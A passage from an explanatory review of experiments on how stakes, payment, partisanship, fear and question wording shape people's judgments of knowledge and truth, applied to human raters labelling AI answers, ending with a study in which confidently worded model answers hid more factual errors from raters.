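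These experiments would be better evidence about truth judgments if Keith and Jane had spoken the same way at both levels of stakes. If readers become less sure of a claim because a character says he doesn't know, raters might also find an answer's claims less likely when the answer hedges, whatever the stakes.

Deference to Bob could have hidden a larger difference than the small one Rose and colleagues found, if readers took his word however much he stood to lose. It can't have produced the small difference, because Bob says "I know" in both versions. Pinillos discusses two ways Bob's confidence might have misled readers. DeRose suggests that when someone says he knows, listeners tend to relax their standards so that the remark counts as true. Pinillos had earlier suggested that readers try to explain why Bob sounds so sure with so much at risk, and conclude that his evidence must be better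 than it looks. They may suppose, for example, that banks in his town rarely change their hours. The stricter question should have weakened the influence of Bob's claim to know, but it doesn't stop readers from assuming he has better evidence than the story describes.

### A missing step, or too much distance

Pinillos now prefers another explanation. On his account, philosophers who read about the large cheque conclude that Bob shouldn't assume the bank will be open on Saturday, and from this they infer that he doesn't know it will be. Ordinary readers notice the cheque but don't draw the first conclusion, so Pinillos wrote that conclusion into the story. He ended the high-stakes version by stating that, because the stakes were high, it was not appropriate for the couple to assume on Bob's evidence that the bank would be open. In the low-stakes version, he stated that it was appropriate.

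He excluded 11 of the 100 participants for failing comprehension checks. Of the rest, 35 of 49 low-stakes readers (71%) said Bob knew, compared with 5 of 40 high-stakes readers (12.5%). Cramér's V was 0.58, about ten times the value in the original experiment.

The added sentence changed along with the stakes, so either could have influenced readers' answers. Pinillos argues that the stakes still matter, because they are what makes the assumption inappropriate. But a reader who learns that Bob shouldn't rely on his evidence could conclude that the evidence is poor, and on every theory of knowledge, poor evidence counts against knowing. Just before the question about knowledge, readers also had to confirm in a comprehension check whether the assumption was appropriate. A version in which the cheque is large but the assumption is still appropriate would separate the two influences.

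Pinillos adds that philosophers may find the missing step easier because they see both versions at once, whereas survey participants usually see only one. This explanation fits less well with the experiment on Elaine and her vaccine. Participants in that experiment read all four levels and still showed no clear effect, although they read other stories in between.

He finds some support in a study by Turri, Buckwalter and Rose about an intelligence officer who hears either that a foreign operative has given up his diet and stopped jogging, or that he is selling weapons to a terrorist. Using an algorithm that looks for causal structure in survey answers, the researchers inferred that readers' views about whether she should put the claim in her report caused their views about whether she knew it. Raising the stakes affected judgments of knowledge in one of their experiments but not in another.

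Jackson thinks the problem lies in reading about strangers. In his example, a man would normally judge that his car won't be stolen if he leaves it on Pine Street for two hours. With a million dollars in the glove box, he would judge only that the car was very probably safe, and might look for a garage. Jackson proposes that people adopt the level of caution a task requires when the task is "psychologically close", meaning that it faces them, or someone close to them, here and now. Readers can understand that Bob's cheque matters without feeling any of the caution they would feel in his place.

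Pinillos replies that one added sentence seems unlikely to have made his readers feel closer to Bob, yet it produced a large effect. Another problem with Jackson's proposal is that it predicts vignette studies will fail, so another failure can't count against it. Jackson acknowledges that the proposal needs testing in experiments that resemble real life, and his example of such caution comes from the task with moving dots, in which people were earning money.

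If distance does matter, raters may be more like the readers than like Bob. A rater judging advice for a man with a fever will never meet him, and may feel his danger little more than readers feel the risk to Bob's cheque. The null results would then be useful evidence about ordinary rating work, even if they are a poor guide to how people judge their own affairs.

### How many checks before Peter knows?

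In an earlier study, Pinillos let participants decide how much evidence was enough, because he worried that readers of stories like Bob's assume the character has better evidence than the story states. In his story, a student named Peter has written a paper for an English class. In the low-stakes version, a typo would hardly matter, while in the high-stakes version, one typo would push his grade below an important threshold. Participants said how many times Peter has to proofread the paper before he knows that it contains no typos. The median answer was two at low stakes and five at high stakes.

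A rough calculation gives an idea of what that difference could mean. Suppose there is an even chance that the paper contains one typo, and that each reading has a fresh 60% chance of catching it. If the typo is there, Peter will miss it n times in a row with probability 0.4ⁿ. After n readings that turn up nothing, the probability that the paper is clean is

1 / (1 + 0.4ⁿ)

The probability that the paper is clean is 0.86 after two readings and 0.99 after five. By the threshold formula, a threshold of 0.86 suits someone for whom wrongly calling the paper clean is about six times as bad as wrongly declining to, and a threshold of 0.99 suits someone for whom it is almost a hundred times as bad. So people may have given these answers because they think knowledge requires more certainty when more is at stake, or because they think a student with more at stake should be more careful, whatever knowledge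 requires.

Buckwalter and Schaffer (2015), in *Knowledge, Stakes, and Mistakes*, argued for the second interpretation. Participants were answering how often Peter "has to" proofread his paper before he knows it has no typos, and what someone has to do depends on the stakes whether or not knowledge does. When Buckwalter and Schaffer replaced "knows" with "believes", "guesses" or "hopes", the stakes still affected the answers. The requirements for hoping are unlikely to explain this, since Peter can hope that his paper has no typos without reading it. These results suggest that many participants were saying how careful Peter ought to be.

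Francis and colleagues offer a partial reply. They took the six stories that had shown no clear effect with fixed evidence and asked 109 people how much checking the characters needed. In one story, some participants said how many times Elaine "needs" to consult her checklist before she knows that she is making the vaccine correctly, while others said how many times she "can" consult it and still not know. The "can" question is about what is possible, not what she ought to do. Answers to both questions still rose with the stakes, except in a story about a fire risk to someone's possessions, where only the "needs" question showed the effect.

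In the two stories about people's lives, the numbers levelled off after the third level of stakes. For the vaccine, going from 15 deaths to 100 made no reliable further difference. In two of the six stories, the overall effect of stakes became statistically significant only after the researchers removed extreme answers. Only two stories showed an effect in all three experiments they ran with this design.

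Participants could also answer "never" if they thought no amount of checking would be enough. In one of the three experiments, these answers became more common as the stakes rose. Because the instruction for "never" does not contain "needs" or "has to", Francis and colleagues take this as a tentative sign that stakes affect judgments about knowledge itself. The wording of the question had a much larger effect than the stakes. In their first experiment with this design, 22% of answers to the reverse question were "never", compared with 2% of answers to the ordinary one, apparently because asking how someone could fail to know makes people think of ways to fail.

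Other explanations are possible. Gerken (2017), in *On Folk Epistemology*, proposes that people treat a question about knowing as a question about when it would be reasonable to act. Francis and colleagues reply that this doesn't easily fit the reverse question, which can't be read as asking how much evidence someone should gather before acting. On Nagel's account, people would imagine the worried Peter as still undecided and therefore as not yet knowing. But when Pinillos ran a version in which Peter explicitly forms the belief that there are no typos, the stakes still affected the answers. Participants might still have imagined that Peter held the belief less confidently when his grade was at stake.

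Different teams had mostly put the two kinds of question to different people. Porter and colleagues (2024) used both in *A Puzzle about Knowledge Ascriptions*, a study of 17 populations in 11 countries. They found a stakes effect when they asked how much evidence a person would need to know something, but none when they fixed the evidence and asked whether the person knew. This makes it much less likely that the earlier disagreement came from differences between samples or laboratories. According to *The Stakes Effect* (Shurakov, 2025), they concluded that people's beliefs about how much evidence knowledge requires don't match how they credit others with knowledge.

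A rater could show the same mismatch by saying that nobody should call a maximum dose known without checking three sources, then marking the figure "true" because it looks familiar and she can't check it on the form. The studies of Peter and Elaine are better evidence of how long she would search, given the chance, than of how she rates a claim without checking it.

### Standing by "I know"

*Much at Stake in Knowledge* (Dinges and Zakkou, 2021) uses a version of the bank story in which the reader is the speaker. You have a paycheck to deposit, and a colleague, Peter, asks whether you know if the bank will be open tomorrow, a Saturday. You remember that it was open on a Saturday three weeks ago, and you say you know it will be open.

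Then your partner phones. In the neutral version, the call is about a sick child, watering the plants and making dinner. In the high-stakes version, your partner says the money must be in the account by Saturday to cover a very important bill, and you realize that finding the bank closed would be a disaster. In the counter-evidence version, your partner has learned from a sign at another branch that it no longer opens on Saturdays, and you can make out a similar sign here. Peter asks whether you stand by what you said, and you choose "I do" or "I don't".

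Dinges and Zakkou found that far more people gave up the claim when the stakes rose than after neutral news. They found a similar but weaker effect with a story about proofreading. Shurakov then repeated and extended the bank experiment. The table shows the share of people who chose "I don't".

| Experiment | Neutral news | Raised stakes | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinges and Zakkou, bank | 9.8% | 48% | 96.1% |
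| Dinges and Zakkou, typo | 5.9% | 24% | 58% |
| Shurakov, bank, "I know" | 7% | 53% | 95% |
| Shurakov, bank, "Peter knows" | 11% | 61% | 94% |
| Shurakov, bank, only people who first chose "I know" | 6% | 43% | 95% |

The last row answers an objection to the original design, in which the story has the reader say "I know". A reader who never thought a three-week-old memory was good enough may drop that claim at the first opportunity. Shurakov therefore let 450 new participants choose between "I know the bank will be open tomorrow" and "I don't know". He set aside the 53 who chose "I don't know" and told the others about the phone call. The share who gave up their claim at high stakes was ten points lower than in his first experiment, a difference that was not statistically significant, and still 37 points higher than after neutral news. Deference to a speaker can't explain this, because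 these participants had chosen the claim themselves.

In the first experiment, which covered both the "I know" and the "Peter knows" stories, he excluded 225 of 922 people for failing a question about the details, and analysed the first 100 valid answers in each of the six groups. The question asked how long ago *you* had been at the bank on a Saturday. In the stories about Peter, the right answer was that you hadn't mentioned any such visit, so someone who remembered the three weeks but missed the switch from you to Peter would fail. Since people answered the question after reading about the phone call, the exclusions could have removed different kinds of reader from different groups. But the groups would have to differ greatly in who was excluded to produce a gap of 46 points between neutral news and raised stakes.

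In the version about Peter, Peter remembers the Saturday visit, and you tell your partner that Peter knows the bank will be open. The important bill is still yours. When the stakes were high, 61% no longer stood by the claim that Peter knows, although nothing had changed for Peter. Contextualists can explain this easily, since the speaker's own stakes have risen. Interest-relative invariantists need an extra assumption, such as that people project their own worry onto Peter. This vignette result is the closest to a rater's situation because a rater also judges other people's claims, though she wouldn't normally suffer the loss herself.

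The retraction studies differ from Rose and colleagues' work in several ways at once, so their results don't show that Rose and colleagues missed a large stakes effect. In the retraction studies, the reader is the speaker and has a partner waiting for the money, which on Jackson's account should make the problem feel closer. She also sees the stakes change partway through, and she is asked whether she stands by a statement rather than whether it is true. The neutral call is also an imperfect comparison, because it has nothing to do with the bank and gives the reader no reason to reconsider, while the other calls do. A call that mentioned the bank without raising the stakes or giving evidence would be a fairer test.

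Even if the stakes did cause the change, the answer "I don't" could mean several things. A reader may have become less sure that the bank will be open, perhaps because the word "disaster" made her picture it closed. Shurakov reports that Dinges and Zakkou examined this possibility and found that thinking of more ways to be wrong explained only part of the effect. Or she may be exactly as sure as before but think that "I know" now requires more. Or she may still think that she knows, but not want her family to rely on her word when so much is at stake. Shurakov concedes that a person can decline to stand by a claim without taking it back.

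His measure of confidence doesn't help separate these, because he asked people how confident they were in their answer, not how likely they thought it was that the bank would be open. Asking for that probability before and after the call would show who had become less sure. Asking whether it is true that the bank will be open would show whether people who hesitate to say "I know" also hesitate to say "true".

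## Experiments that pay people or give them an interest in the answer

Readers of the bank stories lost nothing if they judged Bob wrongly, but in other experiments the people judging have something to gain or lose. Usually the researchers pay for correct answers. This gives nobody a reason to favour one side's facts, so if payment makes answers less one-sided, something besides a wish to be right was influencing the unpaid answers. A few researchers instead give people a reason to prefer one answer and measure whether they lean towards it.

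### Paying partisans to be right

Politics suits payment experiments because many people would like the facts to favour their party. In 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency, an American election survey asked whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980. The rate had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%. More than 80% of strong Republicans said it had got better, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did.

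Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested whether answers like these show what people believe. They surveyed nationally representative samples of 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008, both while George W. Bush was president. Respondents estimated figures such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, with a time limit that made it hard to look anything up. The researchers offered some respondents a dollar for each correct answer in 2004 and two dollars in 2008. In 2008 they instead told another group that the questions had right and wrong answers and that it was "really important" to answer accurately.

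A wrong estimate could make the economy look better or worse than it was, and so flatter one party or the other. The researchers defined partisan bias as the percentage of answers that erred in favour of the respondent's own party, minus the percentage that erred against it. Across the two surveys, payment cut this bias from 11.5 points to 6.1. The 2008 results also show what the appeal did:

| Group in 2008 | Errors favouring own party | Correct | Errors against own party | Partisan bias, in points |
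|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or appeal | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 |
| Two dollars per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 |
| Appeal for accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 |

The appeal reduced bias about as much as the money did, but people got hardly any more questions right. They made fewer errors that favored their party and more that didn't. For example, a Democrat who suspects she has been too gloomy about the economy under a Republican may overcorrect. We can't calculate d′ or c because people gave estimates instead of judging claims true or false, but the appeal seems to have changed which way people leaned more than how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

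These estimates are imprecise. The 2008 reductions of 6.1 points for money and 6.6 for the appeal have standard errors of 3.8 and 3.5, and the researchers used one-sided tests. Neither reduction would be significant at the 5% level on the more usual two-sided test, though the effect of payment across both surveys narrowly would be.

*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) similarly found that small payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions. Prior and colleagues put this reduction at slightly more than half, and report that the gap shrank further when people could also earn money by answering "don't know". Many of the partisan answers were apparently guesses by people who recognized that they didn't know. Bullock put it more strongly in Northwestern IPR's *How Does Partisanship Shape Voters'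 Perception of the Facts?*, saying that the gap collapses with even slight encouragement to say "I don't know".

Prior and colleagues had offered no such option and urged people to guess. An unsure rater also has to guess when a rating form has only two buttons, and her sympathies may determine which one she presses.

### True headlines that favour the other side

Testing both true and false claims can show more about what payment changes. In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) asked Americans to judge whether 16 political headlines were accurate. Eight were true and eight false, and half of each set appealed more to Democrats and half to Republicans. The researchers promised some participants up to a dollar for correct answers, with the full dollar for 15 correct and 50 cents for 13.

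In the first of four experiments, with 462 people, payment raised the average number of correct answers slightly, from 10.4 to 11.0. Nearly all of the gain came from true headlines that favoured the other party. Unpaid participants marked 38% of these as accurate, and paid participants marked 52%. The published averages imply that participants marked about 32% of the false headlines favouring their own party as accurate without payment, and 30% with it. Unpaid participants were therefore nearly as likely to accept a false headline that favoured their own party as a true one that favoured the other.

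The same pattern appeared when Rathje and colleagues combined the paid and unpaid groups from all four experiments (2,092 people). Payment increased belief in all eight true headlines and did not significantly reduce belief in any of the false ones. Correct "true" verdicts rose with no matching rise in mistaken ones, so in signal detection terms, d′ went up and c went down. People separated true headlines from false ones a little better, and they were also more willing to say "true", especially about the other party's news.

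Conservatives judged fewer headlines correctly than liberals. Rathje and colleagues report that payment closed about half of this gap, but their calculation compares paid conservatives with unpaid liberals. Payment improved liberals' answers too, so paying everyone would narrow the gap by less.

The second experiment, with 998 people, added a group that could earn up to a dollar by identifying which headlines members of their party would like if they shared them. This group then judged whether each headline was accurate, with no payment for being right. Another group could earn money for both tasks.

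| What participants could earn money for | Average correct out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 |
| Accuracy | 11.0 |
| Identifying what their party would like | 9.8 |
| Both | 10.4 |

Rathje and colleagues conclude that the partisan reward reduced accuracy. On average, the two groups offered it judged about 0.4 fewer headlines correctly than the two groups that weren't, a statistically significant difference. But among people who weren't paid for accuracy, the drop from 10.0 to 9.8 was not significant. The evidence is clearer that people offered both rewards did worse than people paid only for accuracy.

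The reward in this experiment only made participants think about their own side's tastes just before they judged accuracy. They earned nothing for calling a welcome headline true, so any effect on their accuracy judgments carried over from the question about tastes. Raters may be distracted in a similar way if their employer rewards agreement with colleagues.

### Hidden beliefs or harder thinking

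Researchers disagree about what payment does to people's answers. One view is that partisans know the awkward facts but conceal them, much as a football fan insists that the referee was wrong. Payment makes this cheering expensive, so people report what they really believe. Another view is that unpaid people answer sincerely but with very little thought, and payment makes them think harder. If raters are cheering, their beliefs are sound and only their recorded ratings are wrong, but if they are answering too quickly, they would be misled themselves.

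Some of Prior and colleagues' results suggest hidden beliefs, or at least hidden information. Without payment or an appeal, people who knew more about politics in general gave more biased answers about the economy. Payment and the appeal removed this pattern by reducing bias among knowledgeable people, and made no difference to people who knew little. Offering people two dollars doesn't teach them the unemployment rate, so the knowledgeable people must have already had the unflattering information or been able to work it out.

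People who have the information to answer correctly may still give a wrong answer sincerely. Prior and colleagues describe several ways party loyalty might shape an answer. A person may knowingly give a false one. She may search her memory and stop as soon as she finds something that suits her. Or she may have no figure in mind and reason that unemployment must be high because the other party holds the White House. Only the first is insincere. They call all of these "motivated responding" and distinguish them from motivated processing, in which people dismiss unwelcome information when they encounter it. Their experiments can't show how common each way of answering was.

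*Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a 2019 review by Bullock and Lenz, notes that political scientists widely regard many survey answers as constructed on the spot, which makes it doubtful that respondents had a belief to report. A rater who sees a claim about a painkiller for the first time is also likely to form her view while rating it. Payment could then change the view she forms, rather than reveal one she already held.

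Rathje and colleagues found that paid participants spent slightly longer on each headline, which fits the idea that they thought harder. But the researchers also had to rule out that the *paid* answers were insincere. The instructions said that independent fact-checkers had determined the correct answers, so a participant who distrusted fact-checkers could have earned money by guessing their verdicts.

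To test whether participants were only guessing what fact-checkers think, the fourth experiment included a group that received no money for accuracy. These participants read that most people value accuracy and that sharing false stories harms a person's reputation, and the researchers told them they would receive feedback on their accuracy. They marked 44% of the other party's true headlines as accurate, compared with 35% in the control group and 49% in the paid group. Rathje and colleagues argue that guessing can't explain the whole effect, since this group had no financial reason to do it. The result supports this argument, but people who expect feedback may also guess in order to get a good mark. More directly, few participants reported answering against their beliefs to earn money.

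### Claims that hardly anyone has heard before

If payment works by getting people to admit what they already know, it should have less effect on claims whose truth they have no way of knowing. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) tested such claims in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*. They summarized 20 politically sensitive findings from academic journals in tweet-length messages and reversed half of the messages so that they contradicted the evidence. American liberals and conservatives then chose to "share" each message if they believed it or "discard" it if they didn't.

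In the first study, with 350 people, half received a flat fee, while the others also gained 10 cents for each correct classification and lost 10 cents for each mistake. In the second, with 402 people, the gain and the loss were each $1.50. With these incentives, partisan differences fell by 33.5% in the first study and 21.6% in the second. The studies recruited people through different websites, so the smaller reduction in the second doesn't show that larger payments work less well. But weak incentives are unlikely to explain why most of the bias remained. In the second study, the remaining bias cost participants an average of $7.20.

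Stein and colleagues report how often people accepted true and false messages of each kind, which is enough to calculate sensitivity and the response criterion. The values in the table are rough because they are calculated as if each group were one rater.

| Group | d′, messages that suit own side | d′, messages that suit other side | c, messages that suit own side | c, messages that suit other side |
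|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, flat fee | 0.42 | 0.38 | −0.26 | 0.45 |
| First study, 10 cents | 0.61 | 0.58 | −0.10 | 0.38 |
| Second study, flat fee | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.18 | 0.64 |
| Second study, $1.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | −0.12 | 0.52 |

Sensitivity was low throughout, as one would expect for findings that only experts know, and differed little between welcome and unwelcome messages. The partisan difference was in the criterion, in that people were more willing to say "true" when a message suited their side. Payment raised sensitivity a little for both kinds of message and narrowed the gap between the two criteria, but most of the gap remained.

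A difference in c could mean that people found the welcome messages more plausible, or that they needed less convincing before sharing them. A third study, with 592 people, is relevant here because it varied the cost of wrongly saying "true". People earned a reward for sharing a true message, paid a penalty for sharing a false one, and neither gained nor lost money by discarding a message. By the threshold formula, sharing was worthwhile only if their credence that the message was true was at least penalty / (reward + penalty). This threshold was 0.25 with a reward of $1.50 and a penalty of 50 cents, 0.5 with both at $1.50, and 0.75 with a reward of 50 cents and a penalty of $1.50.

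Even at a threshold of 0.75, the payments reduced partisan bias by only 39% for true messages and 44% for false ones. If people had little idea whether the messages were true and guessed from their politics, with credences of perhaps 0.55 for welcome messages and 0.45 for unwelcome ones, they should have discarded both at that threshold, and the partisan difference should have disappeared. Stein and colleagues conclude that many participants sincerely and confidently believed what suited their side.

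That conclusion assumes participants understood the payments and acted on them. Participants who ignored the penalties and shared any message they thought more likely true than false would show the same partisan difference at every threshold. Asking them for a probability as well as a choice would show whether they gave the welcome messages a probability above 0.75 of being true.

Sincere partisan belief need not be biased, if bias means that the answer changes while the evidence stays the same. Liberals and conservatives read different news and trust different sources, so they can reasonably disagree about a new finding. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have relied on related claims they had met before. Some of the remaining gap may come from past wishful reasoning, but the experiment can't measure how much. Only the part of the gap that changed with payment clearly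 depended on incentives, and it was roughly a fifth to a third of the total in the first two studies.

### When one answer means an electric shock

Experimenters can remove differences in background evidence by using meaningless patterns, and can control which answer a person would like to be true. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) did this in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, which reports five experiments with a total of 1,714 people. Participants saw a pattern on a screen and earned a bonus for correctly identifying which of two types it was. In the first experiment, one type carried a threat. If the pattern was of that type, the participant had a one-in-three chance of receiving a mild electric shock within eight seconds of answering. In the other experiments, the threat was a loss of money.

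The answer didn't affect the shock, so the best policy was to report the pattern accurately. The researchers kept changing which pattern was dangerous, so a general preference for one pattern couldn't distort the result. They measured wishful thinking as accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on dangerous ones.

This measure tracks the response criterion. Let H be the share of safe patterns that a person calls safe, and F the share of dangerous patterns that she calls safe. Her accuracy on dangerous patterns is 1 − F, so the measure equals

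H − (1 − F) = H + F − 1

The difference between accuracy on safe patterns and accuracy on dangerous ones is zero exactly when c is zero. If a participant identifies 80% of safe patterns and 70% of dangerous ones, the difference is 10 percentage points, d′ is about 1.4 and c is about −0.16, so she leans towards "safe". Her average accuracy, 75%, reflects how well she tells the two types apart. The design can therefore separate a loss of sensitivity from a lean towards the welcome answer. If fear had only made people answer at random more often, they would have done worse on both types.

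In every experiment by Engelmann and colleagues, participants were less accurate when the pattern meant they might get a shock or lose money, and the effect was larger when the patterns were harder to tell apart. This is better evidence about belief than most of the political experiments provide, because participants had no party to support and lost money by answering insincerely. Some might have felt that answering "safe" would protect them, but the researchers report evidence against this. They didn't find wishful thinking when the outcome was a possible gain. In the fifth experiment, with 600 people, participants showed wishful thinking when the researchers described the outcomes as losses and pessimism when they described them as gains.

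According to Engelmann and colleagues, earlier laboratory work dealt almost entirely with gains rather than losses, and several experiments found no wishful thinking. The focus on gains may explain why the results were so mixed. Engelmann's team also describes a 2007 review by Krizan and Windschitl, which combined the results of many studies and found that people's wishes influenced their predictions but not their stated confidence or probabilities. For example, people may predict that their team will win without thinking a win more probable.

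Higher pay for accuracy often failed to reduce wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues varied the bonus by factors of up to 200. In the first three experiments, where extra effort was of little use, participants with more to earn took longer and reported concentrating harder, but were no more accurate and no less wishful. In the fourth experiment, participants could collect more information by choosing to study the pattern for longer. Larger bonuses reduced wishful thinking in this experiment, specifically among those who put in more effort and became more accurate.

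The rater who has taken the dose in answer A for years is in a somewhat similar position. She would be frightened to learn that the dose was too high, and she has only a vague memory to go on. If these results carry over from flashing patterns to medical claims, she will lean towards calling A's figure true, and a bonus for accuracy will do little unless she can look the dose up. A rater who fears for the man with the fever, rather than for herself, has a reason to be cautious, because a cautious rating might keep a wrong "true" from hurting him. Engelmann's participants had no such reason, since they could do nothing to prevent the shock. Danger may therefore make a rater more or less willing to say "true", depending on who is in danger and whether her answer can protect them.

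### More than a month's income

Most of these payments came to a few dollars, so they don't show whether very large sums would make people judge better. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) tested rewards that few researchers could afford to offer in a rich country. They gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi tasks that reliably produce errors, and offered them nothing, a standard laboratory payment, or a sum 100 times larger, worth more than a month's income.

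The tasks covered four well-known mistakes. In base-rate neglect, people judge from the details of a case and ignore how common such cases are. In anchoring, a number they have just seen pulls their estimate towards it. In failures of contingent thinking, they don't work through what would follow in different possible situations. In errors of intuitive reasoning, they accept the first answer that comes to mind.

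Very high rewards made students take 40% longer, but their performance improved only slightly or not at all. The largest improvements came from relying less on intuition, which makes sense because people can often catch a hasty answer by looking at it again. The money did not come close to eliminating the error in any task.

Enke and colleagues studied mistakes in which nobody wanted a particular answer to be true, so their results don't show how large rewards would affect partisan or wishful thinking. The tasks also don't divide neatly into true and false claims, which calculating d′ and c would require. But students had no reason to give an answer they thought was wrong when a month's income depended on it, so the errors very probably lay in their judgment and not just in what they reported. The results also show that time spent on a task is a poor measure of quality. If raters slow down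 after their pay goes up, their employer can infer that they are trying harder, but needs an answer key to find out whether they are right more often.

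## Labelling experiments that vary the question or the wording

Raters look at something and tick boxes about it, which is different from betting on headlines or watching for dangerous patterns. Researchers have also run experiments on this kind of work, varying the question, the tone of the answer or what raters believe about the system they are training. Most of these researchers were studying the quality of the resulting data rather than the effect of stakes, so readers usually have to infer any practical pressure on the raters.

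### Is the skirt short, or does it break the dress code?

Suppose a school bans short skirts and wants a model to enforce the ban. A developer could ask people which skirts are short and have a computer count those skirts as violations. This works only if people who call a skirt short would also say that it breaks the rule, which *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested.

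The researchers invented four sets of rules, each with three forbidden features. The dress code forbade high skin exposure, clothes with text or pictures, and short shorts or skirts. A school meal could not have a lot of sugar, a significant amount of fried food, or less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. An apartment building's rules banned dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. A discussion forum's rules banned threats, obscene language and negative remarks about race, religion and similar characteristics. For each set, the researchers picked 2,000 photographs or comments in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present. They recruited 3,373 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

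Some of these people gave descriptive labels. Without seeing a rule, they answered yes or no to whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation whenever someone answered yes to at least one. Others gave normative labels by reading the rule, saying whether the item broke it, and then marking the features that justified their verdict. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition.

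In all four settings, people who judged the rule found fewer violations than people who judged the facts. The two methods would have found violations equally often if people had just applied the rule to the facts. For an average item, the share of people finding a violation differed between the methods by about 10 percentage points for clothes and comments, and by 20 for meals and dogs, ignoring the direction of each difference. When opposite differences are allowed to cancel out, the rule group was still lower on average, by less than 8 points for clothes and comments and by 15 to 20 for meals and dogs. A fall from 60% to 40% is about half a standard deviation on the bell curve, as large as the change in the frightened rater's response criterion in the earlier example.

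The share of items whose labels differed by a statistically significant amount ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. At a 5% significance level, chance alone could produce a figure like 3.5%, so the evidence for comments comes from the average difference and not from particular items. Labels differed most on borderline cases. Among meals on which at least a fifth of the feature group's labels disagreed with the rest, 63% received significantly different labels under the rule.

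Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that raters gave the benefit of the doubt because they thought some mistakes were worse than others. Wrongly reporting a violation may harm a person, whereas wrongly calling a skirt short only misdescribes it. Under the threshold formula, a rater who thinks a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation needs a credence of two thirds, instead of one half, before she says "yes". This would be an effect of the label's consequences, but the researchers offer it as one interpretation and didn't measure how bad raters thought each mistake was. The explanation also fits poorly with the results across settings, since the gap was larger for meals and dogs than for people's clothes and comments.

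### What else could explain the gap

People who read the rule also learned what the judgment was for. A dress that shows little skin for a party may show a lot for an office. To check whether this information explained the gap, Balagopalan and colleagues added a third condition, in which people marked features without seeing a rule but knew the context, for example that the question was whether the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", or whether a meal was healthy and wholesome. Their labels still differed significantly from the rule group's. For meals and dogs, the added context made no significant difference to the feature labels. Knowing the context therefore doesn't fully explain the gap, though the experiment doesn't show what about a rule matters.

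Part of it may be arithmetic. Imagine a dog that is slightly large, slightly scruffy and slightly fierce, so that 20% of people tick each feature, independently of the others. The share who tick at least one is

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

and the computer records a violation for nearly half of them. People giving a single verdict on the whole dog might well be more lenient, without any thought for its owner.

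This can't be the full explanation, because the rule group also marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often. But they marked features after giving a verdict, and someone who has just said that a dog is allowed can't consistently add that it is large. Balagopalan and colleagues cite research by Holyoak and others in which people's view of the facts shifted to fit the verdict they were approaching. They also compared verdicts given before and after the features on a subsample of their own items, and found no significant difference. That makes question order a less likely cause, but the verdict could still influence which features people mark, because anyone who has read the rule knows what each tick will imply.

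The rules were also invented, and the labels had no consequences for any student or dog, so any raters who wanted to spare someone were responding to imagined harm. The effect might be stronger with real consequences. The researchers also assigned raters to conditions by releasing batches of jobs one after another, which is weaker than random assignment, although they report that demographic differences don't explain the result.

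A more serious limit for ratings of truth is that "large" and "short" are vague. A dog can be large for an apartment and ordinary for a farm, so raters may have changed what they meant by "large" rather than what they thought of the dog. The experiment is good evidence that people answer a question about a feature differently when the answer also decides whether a rule has been broken, but it is weaker evidence that they would change their minds about a number such as a maximum daily dose, which is not vague.

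The difference also appeared in models trained on the labels. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label, then tested how well the classifiers predicted people's judgments about whether rules were violated. Those trained on descriptive labels predicted too many violations. They lost as much accuracy as when the researchers added errors to 20% to 40% of the labels or discarded at least half of the training data. For comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from switching to a larger model.

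A developer who wants to know whether answer A is accurate could likewise ask raters "Is the figure wrong?" or "Does this answer break our rule against false statements?" If the result carries over, raters will report fewer errors when asked about the rule, though they may care less about being fair to a chatbot than to a person.

### Confident wording and missed errors

An answer's tone can change the verdict of a rater who is checking it for mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions about style before asking them to summarize news, describe products or explain how to do things. One instruction was to respond cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another was to respond authoritatively and persuasively. The models, which included Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, date from 2023 and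 are far weaker than current ones, so their error rates are only of historical interest, but how people judged the answers still matters.

Raters recruited online marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves. The table excludes the model's refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Answers in which raters marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
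|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors about twice as often in the authoritative answers as in the cautious ones, but raters reported errors in the authoritative answers less than a third as often. Raters also marked only 2.6% of the authoritative answers as misrepresenting the user's request, while the researchers found this fault in 19.3%.

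The figures are rough because each of the five styles had only about 60 of the 300 answers. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased judges. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, which may explain why fewer of them were wrong but can't explain why raters marked *more* errors in them. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is also much too wide to be explained by small samples.

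Hosking and colleagues instructed raters to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. Raters earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, however long they took, so every search lowered their hourly pay. This gave them a reason to skip the checking, but no reason to favour one answer over the other. The researchers did not vary the pay, so we can't tell how many errors the flat rate caused.

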